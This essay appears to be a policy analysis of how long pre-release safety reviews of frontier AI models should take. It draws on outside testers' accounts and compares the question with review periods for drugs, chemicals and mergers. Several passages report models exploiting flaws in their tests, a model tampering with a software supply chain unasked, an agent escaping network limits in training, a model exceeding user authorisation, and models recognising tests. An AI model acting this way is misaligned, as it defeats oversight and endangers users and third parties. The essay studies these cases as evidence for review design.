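De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and time limits, from "a reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and often on politics. She thinks the secret framework is closer to the second. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary as an open question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the scheme was a "de facto licensing regime".

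The order's ban on mandatory licensing doesn't fully resolve Thierer's concern. If a company believes that refusing a request will hurt it more than complying, it will wait for approval whether or not the law requires it to. The company might even be better off with a formal licensing system, because it could read the conditions for a licence and appeal if it were denied one.

De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep the tests secret. Export rules on encryption worked this way for decades. The government published thresholds, such as key length in bits, so companies knew whether the rules applied to them, but it kept its assessment methods classified. She wants a developer to be able to predict before its training run ends whether its model will need a review. Larch could then reserve the weeks in advance instead of finding out in February.

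She also wants a maximum length, with release as the default at expiry. To keep a model back for longer, officials would have to name a legal power and state their grounds. Each review would end in one of five results:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named law

The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. De Mooy doesn't suggest a number of days for the maximum. Her default would put pressure on reviewers to finish, and it would protect Larch if they forgot about the file. But an understaffed office would let dangerous models through by being slow. The option of a fixed-length delay reduces that risk, but only if someone has looked at the model closely enough to know that more evidence is needed.

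In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposed bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which hold security clearances and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepted that another assessor would take extra time but thought the delay manageable, because these centres already have the staff and secure buildings. The extra assessment would have to happen either within the 30 days or before they began.

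### Who gains from the secrecy

More than two dozen groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that they ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but they wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public, partly because Congress was considering its own rules.

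They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A company that has seen the rules can design its safeguards and launch schedule to fit them, while one that hasn't may not opt in because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to. A briefed company can also lobby for rules that suit its own products, with no rival there to object. Gold found that the administration had generally kept smaller and open-source firms out of its conversations.

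The size of the disadvantage is less clear. A small developer whose models never come near the threshold loses nothing by not knowing where it is. One that publishes open weights is exempt and can release at any time. Fortune reported that some people expected the exemption to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The harm would fall mainly on companies whose closed models are almost good enough to be covered, and on organisations that want early access as trusted partners but don't know how to qualify.

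The White House replied that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as adding that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The need for secrecy is a fair reason to hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. It doesn't justify hiding when the review period starts or what happens when it ends. The spokesperson's remark only asserts that the government may choose what to disclose.

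### Since October

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already gone to court over the framework. The group had requested the text and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. In September it narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the reviews.

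On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, which came to 60 pages, and claimed it could not release any part of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law makes secret, and privileged discussions within government. The third exemption is an odd fit because the framework was finished and officials had gone over it with several companies.

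The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal did reveal that the framework is only seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed rules on time limits, extensions and appeals, although the agencies may keep those in other documents.

Meanwhile, the office with the most obvious experience of testing models was losing its independence. This Commerce Department centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

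The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office by November. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute its conclusions to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

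Whether a few weeks are enough depends partly on the budget. Forty testers can check much more in thirty days than four can, and a rule that sets only the number of days would allow either. OpenAI seems to have seen the problem, because it asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its report is due around 1 February 2027. Clayton said that settling how companies report incidents was a central priority, and the force is considering whether to make such reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He wanted the government to stay informed at each step without holding companies back. Officials would learn from incident reports what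 has already gone wrong, which could improve later reviews but would not give anyone time to review a model before its release.

Six large technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, in September. On 3 December they agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor already inside a company could begin before a model is finished, without waiting for a 30-day window, but the December commitments don't require the company to delay a release while the auditor works.

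### Compulsory vetting and reports on release day

Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, has argued for making the vetting mandatory. A mandatory rule would cover developers who prefer not to come forward, the group that Sandberg expected a voluntary rule to miss. It would also make the length of the review more important. A company can leave a voluntary review that it finds too slow, but it would have to stay in a mandatory one for as long as the law allows. If the mandatory period is too short, models that nobody has properly tested will receive official approval.

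Some laws avoid the problem by not requiring a review period. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A developer that would be embarrassed to report no outside testing has some reason to arrange it, but the law doesn't set how long the testers must have. Larch could publish its report and release the model to customers at noon on 3 April, giving Californians no advance notice.

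| Scheme | Time before release | Voluntary? | When time runs out | Reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft US order, May 2026 | 90 days | Yes | Not reported | None reported |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, ending at release to trusted partners | Yes | Not specified, but the developer needs no permission | None given |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Two weeks of restricted release | Government request | No end date announced | None published |
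| De Mooy's proposal | A fixed maximum, with no number | Left as it is | Release, unless officials invoke a legal power | No number to explain |
| California's SB 53 | None | No | No waiting period | Not applicable |

The first three periods differ by a factor of more than six, and the same government chose all of them within about six weeks.

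## How long a review takes and what it can find in a plan

Unlike the American government, a few outside testers have published records of how long their work took. These records show how much of an access period is spent on things other than testing. There is much less evidence about plan review, and the best measured case comes from cryptography.

### Two weeks with a model

METR spent 15 days testing earlier versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before the models' release in April 2025, according to OpenAI's system card. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR called this "a relatively short time". It had tested the models only with simple scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and feed back the results, and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores.

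METR published a fuller account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025:

- **4 November:** METR gets an early version of the model.
- **5 November:** METR gets access to the model's written reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions about how it trained and uses the model.
- **7 November:** METR gets a second version.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answers the most critical questions.
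- **11 November:** OpenAI tells METR that the second version is the final one.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results, and that METR should ideally run the tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sends OpenAI a draft report, which it publishes on 19 November.

METR describes the review as taking two weeks, but it collected its main results after the warning on 12 November, which left two days before the draft and a week before publication. METR used the earlier days to read through failed runs by the early version, and found seven faulty tasks in its own test suite.

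The five days OpenAI took to answer METR's questions look avoidable. One question was whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning, and OpenAI presumably knew the answer before it handed the model over. A plan review could have collected many of these answers months earlier. METR did not verify the answers, although its conclusions depend on them.

The table lists what testers, companies and reporters have disclosed about these and later models. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

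| Model | Outside tester | Time before release | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Scores with better scaffolds; whether the models hid abilities |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | A like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own scaffold; most of the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research and others | "Only days", by one blogger's account | Apollo's whole assessment, reportedly |
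| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | A robust measurement of ability |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None, reportedly | Everything |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the first two periods come from the testers or the developer. The blogger, thezvi, considered the time too short in *Claude Opus 4.6* but gave no number of days. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but this doesn't show when AISI began testing. A British minister told Parliament in January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

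The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give AISI, the UK's safety testing body, access to Mythos 5.1 for pre-release tests, though American organisations reportedly got access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* could not verify the report. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. AISI could still test the model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that it would miss the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch.

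The public usually gets no time for review before a model is released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 5.5, each dated the day the model came out.

### The shortening of tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people, some of them staff and some outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the testing period as six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models.

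TechBriefly also relayed that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a 30-day review of GPT-4 would have ended too early to catch them. But all three outlets were repeating one newspaper's report, so they don't corroborate one another.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development, security tests come under pressure* also quoted a former employee who thought it bad practice to test intermediate versions, though OpenAI said these were almost identical to the final models. METR's experience that November somewhat supports the former employee's view, since a bug in a nearly finished version made a week's results doubtful.

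### How rare a fault a month can catch

Automation helps most with faults that show up at random. If a model does something harmful in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once after

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

runs, or roughly 3/*p*. The table applies this to three measured rates and two hypothetical ones, for an imaginary laboratory that can complete 150 long runs a day.

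| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra attacking the software supply chain in a simulation | 29.2% | 9 | Under 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max exploiting flaws in its tests | 3.6% | 81 | Under 1 |
| o3 exploiting flaws in its tests | 1% | 299 | 2 |
| A rarer fault | 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| A very rare fault | 0.01% | 29,956 | 200 |

The first row comes from an evaluation that AISI published on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's release began. In a simulation, Astra tampered with software that other people would install, though nobody had asked it to. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2 percent with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who thought of this scenario could have found the behaviour in an afternoon, though building the simulation presumably took longer.

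In 30 days the imaginary laboratory could expect to catch faults that occur at least once in about 1,500 runs. Doubling its computers would have the same effect as doubling the period. The laboratory would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and customers who gave the model a million tasks would then see it about a hundred times.

More runs won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research could not get meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason, according to the LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have recognised that it was being tested. METR found no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed, but examined only 81 records of its reasoning.

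METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the runs with exploits as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these measurements robust. Another month of testing on the same tasks would have produced more runs with the same ambiguity.

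METR's larger concern was that training might teach future models to evade the monitoring that catches their misbehaviour. It wrote that a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Reviews with more of this access take longer. METR dates its two wider risk assessments to February–March and August–October 2026. Two weeks seems to be about enough to estimate what one model can do on familiar tests, while assessing the company that trains it takes two or three months.

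### What a training plan can forecast

Reviewers of a plan have no runs to count, so they must rely on forecasts. The quantity they can predict best is the model's average error in predicting text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives the correct one a probability *q*, its error is −ln *q*, which is 0.69 when *q* is one half and 2.30 when *q* is one tenth. The average of this error over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss.

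Scaling laws describe the curve along which this loss falls as computation grows. A simple version is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *C* is the computation, *E* is the error that no amount of computation removes, and *A* and α are constants that developers estimate from smaller runs. The curve assumes a sensible balance between computation and data. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that companies have relied on such curves to make enormous investments with some confidence about the result. He adds that the loss correlates reasonably well with performance on many useful tasks, but that models occasionally display abilities nobody predicted.

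A model's average loss can easily hide an improvement in a particular ability. Suppose one word in 100,000 of the test text concerns engineering viruses, and a new model's loss on those words falls from 2 to 1. This is a big improvement for anyone who wants to engineer a virus, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.00001, a thousandth of the uncertainty in a forecast accurate to 0.01.

Long tasks cause a different problem, because a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of completing the whole task. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). At 99 percent per step, it will succeed about 61 percent of the time. A reviewer who knew how reliable each step would be could predict this jump, but the training plan gives only the computation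 and the data, and nobody has a dependable formula for calculating from those how reliably a model will perform each step of, say, breaking into a computer network.

Two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different abilities, because abilities also depend on later stages of training and on letting a model reason at length before it answers. In January 2025, amid reports that pretraining alone was bringing smaller gains, Caputo noted that companies were turning to these methods.

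Even the finished model's ability depends on the tools and help it is given. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold. METR's preliminary estimate with the scaffold OpenAI had designed for its coding models was under an hour, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, no model could break into a simulated online shop unaided or with hints, but o3 and o4-mini could do it fairly reliably once testers gave them part of the code. A reviewer of a training plan would have to guess which tools people will build for the model after its release.

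Forecasts have had mixed results so far. OpenAI's card reports that o3 and o4-mini exceeded METR's projections from earlier models, and underestimating is the more dangerous error. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was close to the trend, and OpenAI told METR that the result also fitted the growth in its training computation. METR then projected that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that June was lower, at 11.3 hours, but METR had changed its task suite by then, and the horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 40 hours even without considering the other ways to count.

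A rough forecast can still be useful. In April 2025 OpenAI expected its models to soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. It increased its work on safeguards before any model could do so, without needing to know exactly how the next model would score. A plan reviewer could reasonably ask for the same kind of preparation, but would have much weaker grounds for certifying that a planned model will lack a dangerous ability.

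### Incidents during training and testing

Some dangers arise before there is a finished model to review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, METR and others published reports on the incident in August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. A review in the 30 days before a release would have come too late to prevent harm in either case.

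A plan review would have come early enough, but reviewers might not have spotted the weakness. METR described the agents in the July test as supposedly isolated, and OpenAI had also put limits on the network in September. A missing barrier is much easier to notice in a plan than a leaky one. Reviewers would have to attack the barrier to find a leak, and they could do this before the run with human experts or an existing model. A useful plan review would therefore include some practical testing, and the developer would have to build the training environment before the review ended.

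Outside testers face the same problem in their own laboratories. AISI published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and on 1 October described changes to the security of its tests. If a government wants outsiders to examine models like these within 30 days, it will have to make sure secure facilities are ready before the 30 days begin.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest recent example in favour of reviewing the trained model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI presumably did not intend the model to exceed its authority, so its plan would not have revealed the fault. A plan could still have specified which test results would stop the release,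 and reviewers could have judged whether they were strict enough.

OpenAI's own staff found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and no outside reviewer is known to have prompted the decision. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. That evaluation, like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos, happens earlier than a pre-release check, but outsiders learn about it only afterwards.

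### A design that survived years of reading

In 2017 a team of cryptographers submitted an encryption scheme called SIKE to a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was looking for schemes that would resist quantum computers. Anyone could read the design, and experts had strong reasons to attack it, including a $50,000 prize from Microsoft for breaking a small version.

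The scheme's history went back to 2011, when David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, the method it was based on. Two people start from the same elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose solutions mathematicians can add together. Each secretly chooses a route through a vast network of related curves and publishes the curve at the end. They also publish what happens to certain points along the way, so that the other person can continue from there. Both then arrive at the same secret. An attacker who works out either route can find the secret too.

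Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that the extra points could be used to find the route. Their attack guesses a short stretch of the route, combines two curves into a larger object, and checks whether that object splits apart again. It splits if the guess is correct and almost never otherwise, so the attacker can recover the route piece by piece. The attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. The theorem was 14 years old when SIDH appeared and 20 years old when SIKE entered the competition.

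A user called Doge Protocol (2022) alerted NIST's public forum to the result on 30 July 2022, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The program took 62 minutes on a single processor core to break the weakest version of SIKE in the competition. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported about 20 hours for the strongest version and less than five minutes for the one Microsoft had offered a prize for breaking. These are running times for a finished attack. The field took more than four and a half years from SIKE's submission, and about eleven from the original proposal, to find the idea. Castryck and Decru don't say in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* how long they worked on it.

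Researchers had found partial weaknesses before. In slides for a 2023 talk, Castryck and Decru list one attack on versions with unbalanced settings and another on repeated use of the same key, but neither broke SIKE as submitted. A reviewer with a deadline of a month, a year or even four years would probably have reported some limited problems but no fatal flaw. A 30-day period picked at random between the end of 2017 and the end of July 2022 would have had about a 2 percent chance of including the discovery.

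One case can't establish how long reviewers normally need, and SIKE is well known partly because it was broken so late. Faults found in the first week attract less attention. The comparison with AI plans also depends on what reviewers are looking for. They might notice within days, without needing a new theorem, that a training run has an unnecessary internet connection, as in the Larch example. But if a developer's case for safety rests on a new theory of how to control a superhuman system, the reviewers' task is much more like that of SIKE's critics.

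Flaws in an AI plan would be harder to confirm than flaws in SIKE, which had a precise definition of failure. Anyone with the attack program could confirm the SIKE break within an hour. Wei Dai expected AI designs to be harder to prove safe than codes, partly because people can't define friendliness as exactly, and reviewers who disagree about the definition could argue for years over whether they had found a flaw. The plan might also be replaced while they were studying it, since developers can change a training plan within months, whereas SIKE's central idea stayed the same throughout.

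NIST's process did not require anyone to guess when the critics would finish. On 5 July 2022, NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round of study instead of making it a standard, and news of the attack reached the forum 25 days later.

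## What fixed waiting periods do in other fields

Lawmakers in other fields have set fixed waiting periods. In the United States, companies must submit their plans and then wait 30 days before testing a new drug in people or completing a large merger, and 90 days before making a new chemical. A government committee also used to discuss gene-transfer experiments in public before researchers began them. All four are reviews of plans, and they have much longer records than any review of AI.

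### Thirty days before a drug trial

Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug in people must first send an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the results of laboratory and animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug and checks its quality, and the plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold. This rule still applied in 2026.

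If the FDA stays silent, the trial can go ahead. Reviewers who see a problem must normally try to resolve it with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. A hold reverses the default, so the trial can't go ahead until the FDA lifts the hold. The agency must answer within 30 days after the company has responded to every issue, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999).

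In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within 30 days. More than half of these became active within a year. Reviewers cited manufacturing and quality problems most often. Hold rates can be much higher for other products. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the rate for biological products was 26 percent in fiscal year 2021 and then fell to 22 percent and lower. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of applications for plant-based drugs were initially put on hold or withdrawn.

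These rates measure only how often reviewers object. They don't show how many dangerous trials went ahead, or how many of the trials put on hold were safe. Reviewers can even make a plan worse. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) includes an example from a participant at a March 2026 meeting, which an industry group paid for. According to the participant, the FDA insisted that a children's trial start at a higher dose than the company had proposed, so that every patient might benefit. The second and third groups of children suffered reversible toxic effects, and the programme then spent nearly a year on hold.

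The 30-day review is also short compared with the safety studies needed for an application, which the foundation estimates typically take 12 to 18 months. Participants suggested a 14-day review for well-understood products. That would shorten the time from the start of those studies to the end of the review by 16 days, or 3 to 4 percent.

A bigger saving might come from telling companies what they can leave out of their applications. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the acting head of its biologics centre admitted that the existing guidance wasn't written specifically for first trials. Companies fear a hold, so they routinely send more data than reviewers need. In September 2026 the FDA (2026) opened a pilot to review parts of an application before the rest is ready, partly to find problems before the 30 days begin.

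The foundation heard that some hospitals and clinics don't accept the FDA's silence as permission to start a trial and insist on written confirmation, and that many investors are also sceptical of relying on silence. They have some reason to be, since the FDA has occasionally sent comments after day 30.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), trials without informed consent, such as emergency research on patients who can't respond, can't begin without the FDA's written authorisation. The FDA has to decide within 30 days, the same period as for ordinary trials. If it misses that deadline, the emergency trial still has to wait, whereas an ordinary trial could begin.

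### Ninety days for a new chemical

A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The company describes the chemical, its uses and the likely exposure, and supplies the test results it has. The law doesn't require a minimum set of safety tests. The EPA then has 90 days to review the notice. It can extend this period, and the company can agree to suspend it.

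Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if the EPA took no action during the 90-day review period. Congress ended this automatic clearance. The company now has to wait until the EPA has ruled on the chemical's risk, however long that takes.

The EPA usually takes longer than the 90 days it is allowed to review a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the deadline for less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The chemical industry's main trade group has claimed that reviews can take a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The group wants faster reviews, so its figure deserves more caution than GAO's.

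GAO found that the EPA had struggled to recruit and develop the people it needed, and the agency's inspector general also reported a staff shortage. The EPA drafted a plan to improve, but GAO criticised it in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* for not identifying the resources it would require. Companies also cause some of the delay, because when they send more information during the review, the EPA says its staff may have to redo some or all of the risk assessment.

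A longer legal period can't fix a shortage like this. Suppose an office receives 500 notices a year, roughly the EPA's recent average, but can finish only 400. The backlog grows by 100 a year, so after three years a new notice waits behind 300 others, and nobody opens it for nine months. Doubling the deadline to 180 days would bring only the early delays within the legal limit. Hiring enough people to finish another 100 reviews a year would stop the backlog from growing.

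Under the old default, the same staff shortage could have let chemicals into production with little or no examination. The 2016 change shifted the burden of understaffing from the public to the companies. GAO's figures all come from after the change, so they can't show how much of the delay it caused. They also measure speed rather than safety. But Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports that complaints from inside the agency alleged it was putting the 90-day deadline ahead of possible safety risks, and that these complaints prompted the inspector general's investigation.

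### Thirty days for a merger, and a second request

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. They file a standard form with documents about the deal and, in most cases, wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can merge. An agency that wants to block the deal has to go to court.

But either agency can make a "second request" for more information before the 30 days run out. The companies then usually have to wait until 30 days after they have supplied it. If they give notice on 1 March, receive a second request on 31 March and finish answering on 31 July, the wait ends on 30 August, after 182 days instead of 30. The companies spent 122 of those days collecting their own documents.

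Few mergers receive a second request. In fiscal year 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals and the agencies made 41 second requests, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* puts the rate at 2.1 percent, excluding deals for which the agencies had no power to request more information. In February 2025, the agencies also resumed ending the waiting period early for deals that raise no concerns. They can therefore spend most of their time on a few dozen cases.

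The number of long merger reviews can change a lot while the law stays the same. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2025) lists 37 second requests in fiscal year 2023 and 59 in 2024. The 41 in 2025 were almost a third fewer than the year before, though companies reported nearly the same number of deals in both years. The change of administration partway through fiscal year 2025 may explain some of the drop.

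The review changes or stops some deals without a trial. The Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026) counts 18 enforcement actions by the two agencies, ten of them by the department. In four of those ten, the companies restructured the deal after the department raised concerns, and in two they abandoned it before the department sued. The agencies could negotiate because the companies had not merged yet. Separating them after they had combined their staff and factories would have been much harder.

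### Public review of gene-transfer experiments

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's guidelines required researchers to submit their plans for transferring genes into people, along with supporting documents. The committee chose some plans to discuss in public, so how long researchers waited depended on whether it chose their plan and when it next met.

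Melinda Young recounts that the committee gained a stronger role after Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-transfer trial in 1999. Researchers then had to wait for the committee to finish its review before enrolling anyone. But the committee could only advise, and the FDA held the legal power to stop a trial.

In 2016, NIH narrowed the criteria for public review on the advice of the Institute of Medicine. According to guidance from UCLA, the committee would examine a plan only in exceptional cases. A local oversight body had to decide that the plan would benefit significantly from the review, and the plan had to meet another condition, such as using a new vector (the vehicle that carries a gene into cells).

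In April 2019, NIH ended its reviews of individual plans (NIH, 2019). Its main reasons were that researchers were sending the same plans and safety reports to both NIH and the FDA, that the FDA had by then approved gene therapies for sale, and that other safety checks had improved. NIH concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify a kind of oversight that no other area of clinical research received.

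The committee did duplicate FDA review, but it also held public discussions, which the FDA's confidential reviews could not replace. Some of the 43 comments on the proposal pointed out that local biosafety committees learned from these discussions, and a few said that the local committees lacked the expertise to review trials alone. NIH replied that this view undermined the local committees' authority, but that doesn't address whether they had the expertise.

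Another commenter acknowledged that the committee had publicly reviewed few plans since 2016, but suggested that its members might have chosen to review more if they could. NIH had restricted access to the review three years earlier, so the small number of reviews was weak evidence that they weren't needed. NIH kept the committee under a new name to discuss emerging biotechnology in general, and stopped updating its public database of gene-transfer trials.

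### The legal period and the real wait

| Review | What the applicant submits | Legal period | If nobody responds | What lengthens the wait | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | Animal, manufacturing and trial data | 30 days | Trial may begin | Clinical hold | 8.9% of initial drug applications held, 2013 |
| New chemical | Uses, exposure, available test results | 90 days | Stays blocked since 2016 | Extension, suspension, new data, backlog | Typically under 10% on time, 2017–2022 |
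| Large merger | Standard form and deal documents | 30 days in most cases | Merger may close | Second request | 2.1% received one, 2025 |
| Gene transfer | Trial plan and supporting documents | No single length | Researchers had to wait, after the rules became stricter | Selection for public discussion | Ended in 2019 |

A deadline has the most force when the agency loses something by missing it. If day 30 falls on a weekend, the FDA's biologics centre contacts the company by the Friday before to impose a hold. The EPA has less reason to hurry, because the chemical stays blocked even if the agency misses its deadline. But letting projects proceed by default can also lead to hasty objections. A drug reviewer who is short of time can protect patients by imposing a hold. Some companies wanted holds to take effect only after they had used up every appeal, but the FDA defended immediate holds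 in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* by pointing out how little time its reviewers have.

Requests for more data make the legal waiting period an even poorer guide to how long a review takes. The merger rule gives the agencies another 30 days after the answers arrive. METR got no extra time when it waited five days for OpenAI's most important answers, so the wait counted against its two weeks.

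In Australia, a company that wants to start an early drug trial can notify the national regulator, which doesn't assess the data at that stage. The work of scientific and ethical review goes to a research ethics committee instead. This works only if the committees have enough qualified people, and some commenters in the United States doubted that their own local committees did.

### Where AI plans differ

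No regulator has an established list of documents for an AI training plan, and Belfield's list is only a proposal. Without an agreed list, reviewers would spend part of a fixed period deciding what to ask for. Larch might also copy the drug companies and submit far too much, so that nobody could fault it for leaving something out. AI training also has no close equivalent to animal studies, since a small trial version of a model may lack abilities that the full-sized one has.

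Qualified reviewers would also be scarce. The EPA had trouble hiring for a programme that has existed for decades, and many of the people who understand frontier training work for the companies a regulator would review. But on Belfield's figures there would be only five to twenty plans a year, compared with about 500 chemical notices. Twenty reviewers could give each of twenty plans a year of one person's work if the plans arrived at regular intervals. If five arrived together and had to be reviewed within 30 days, each would get only four months of one person's work.

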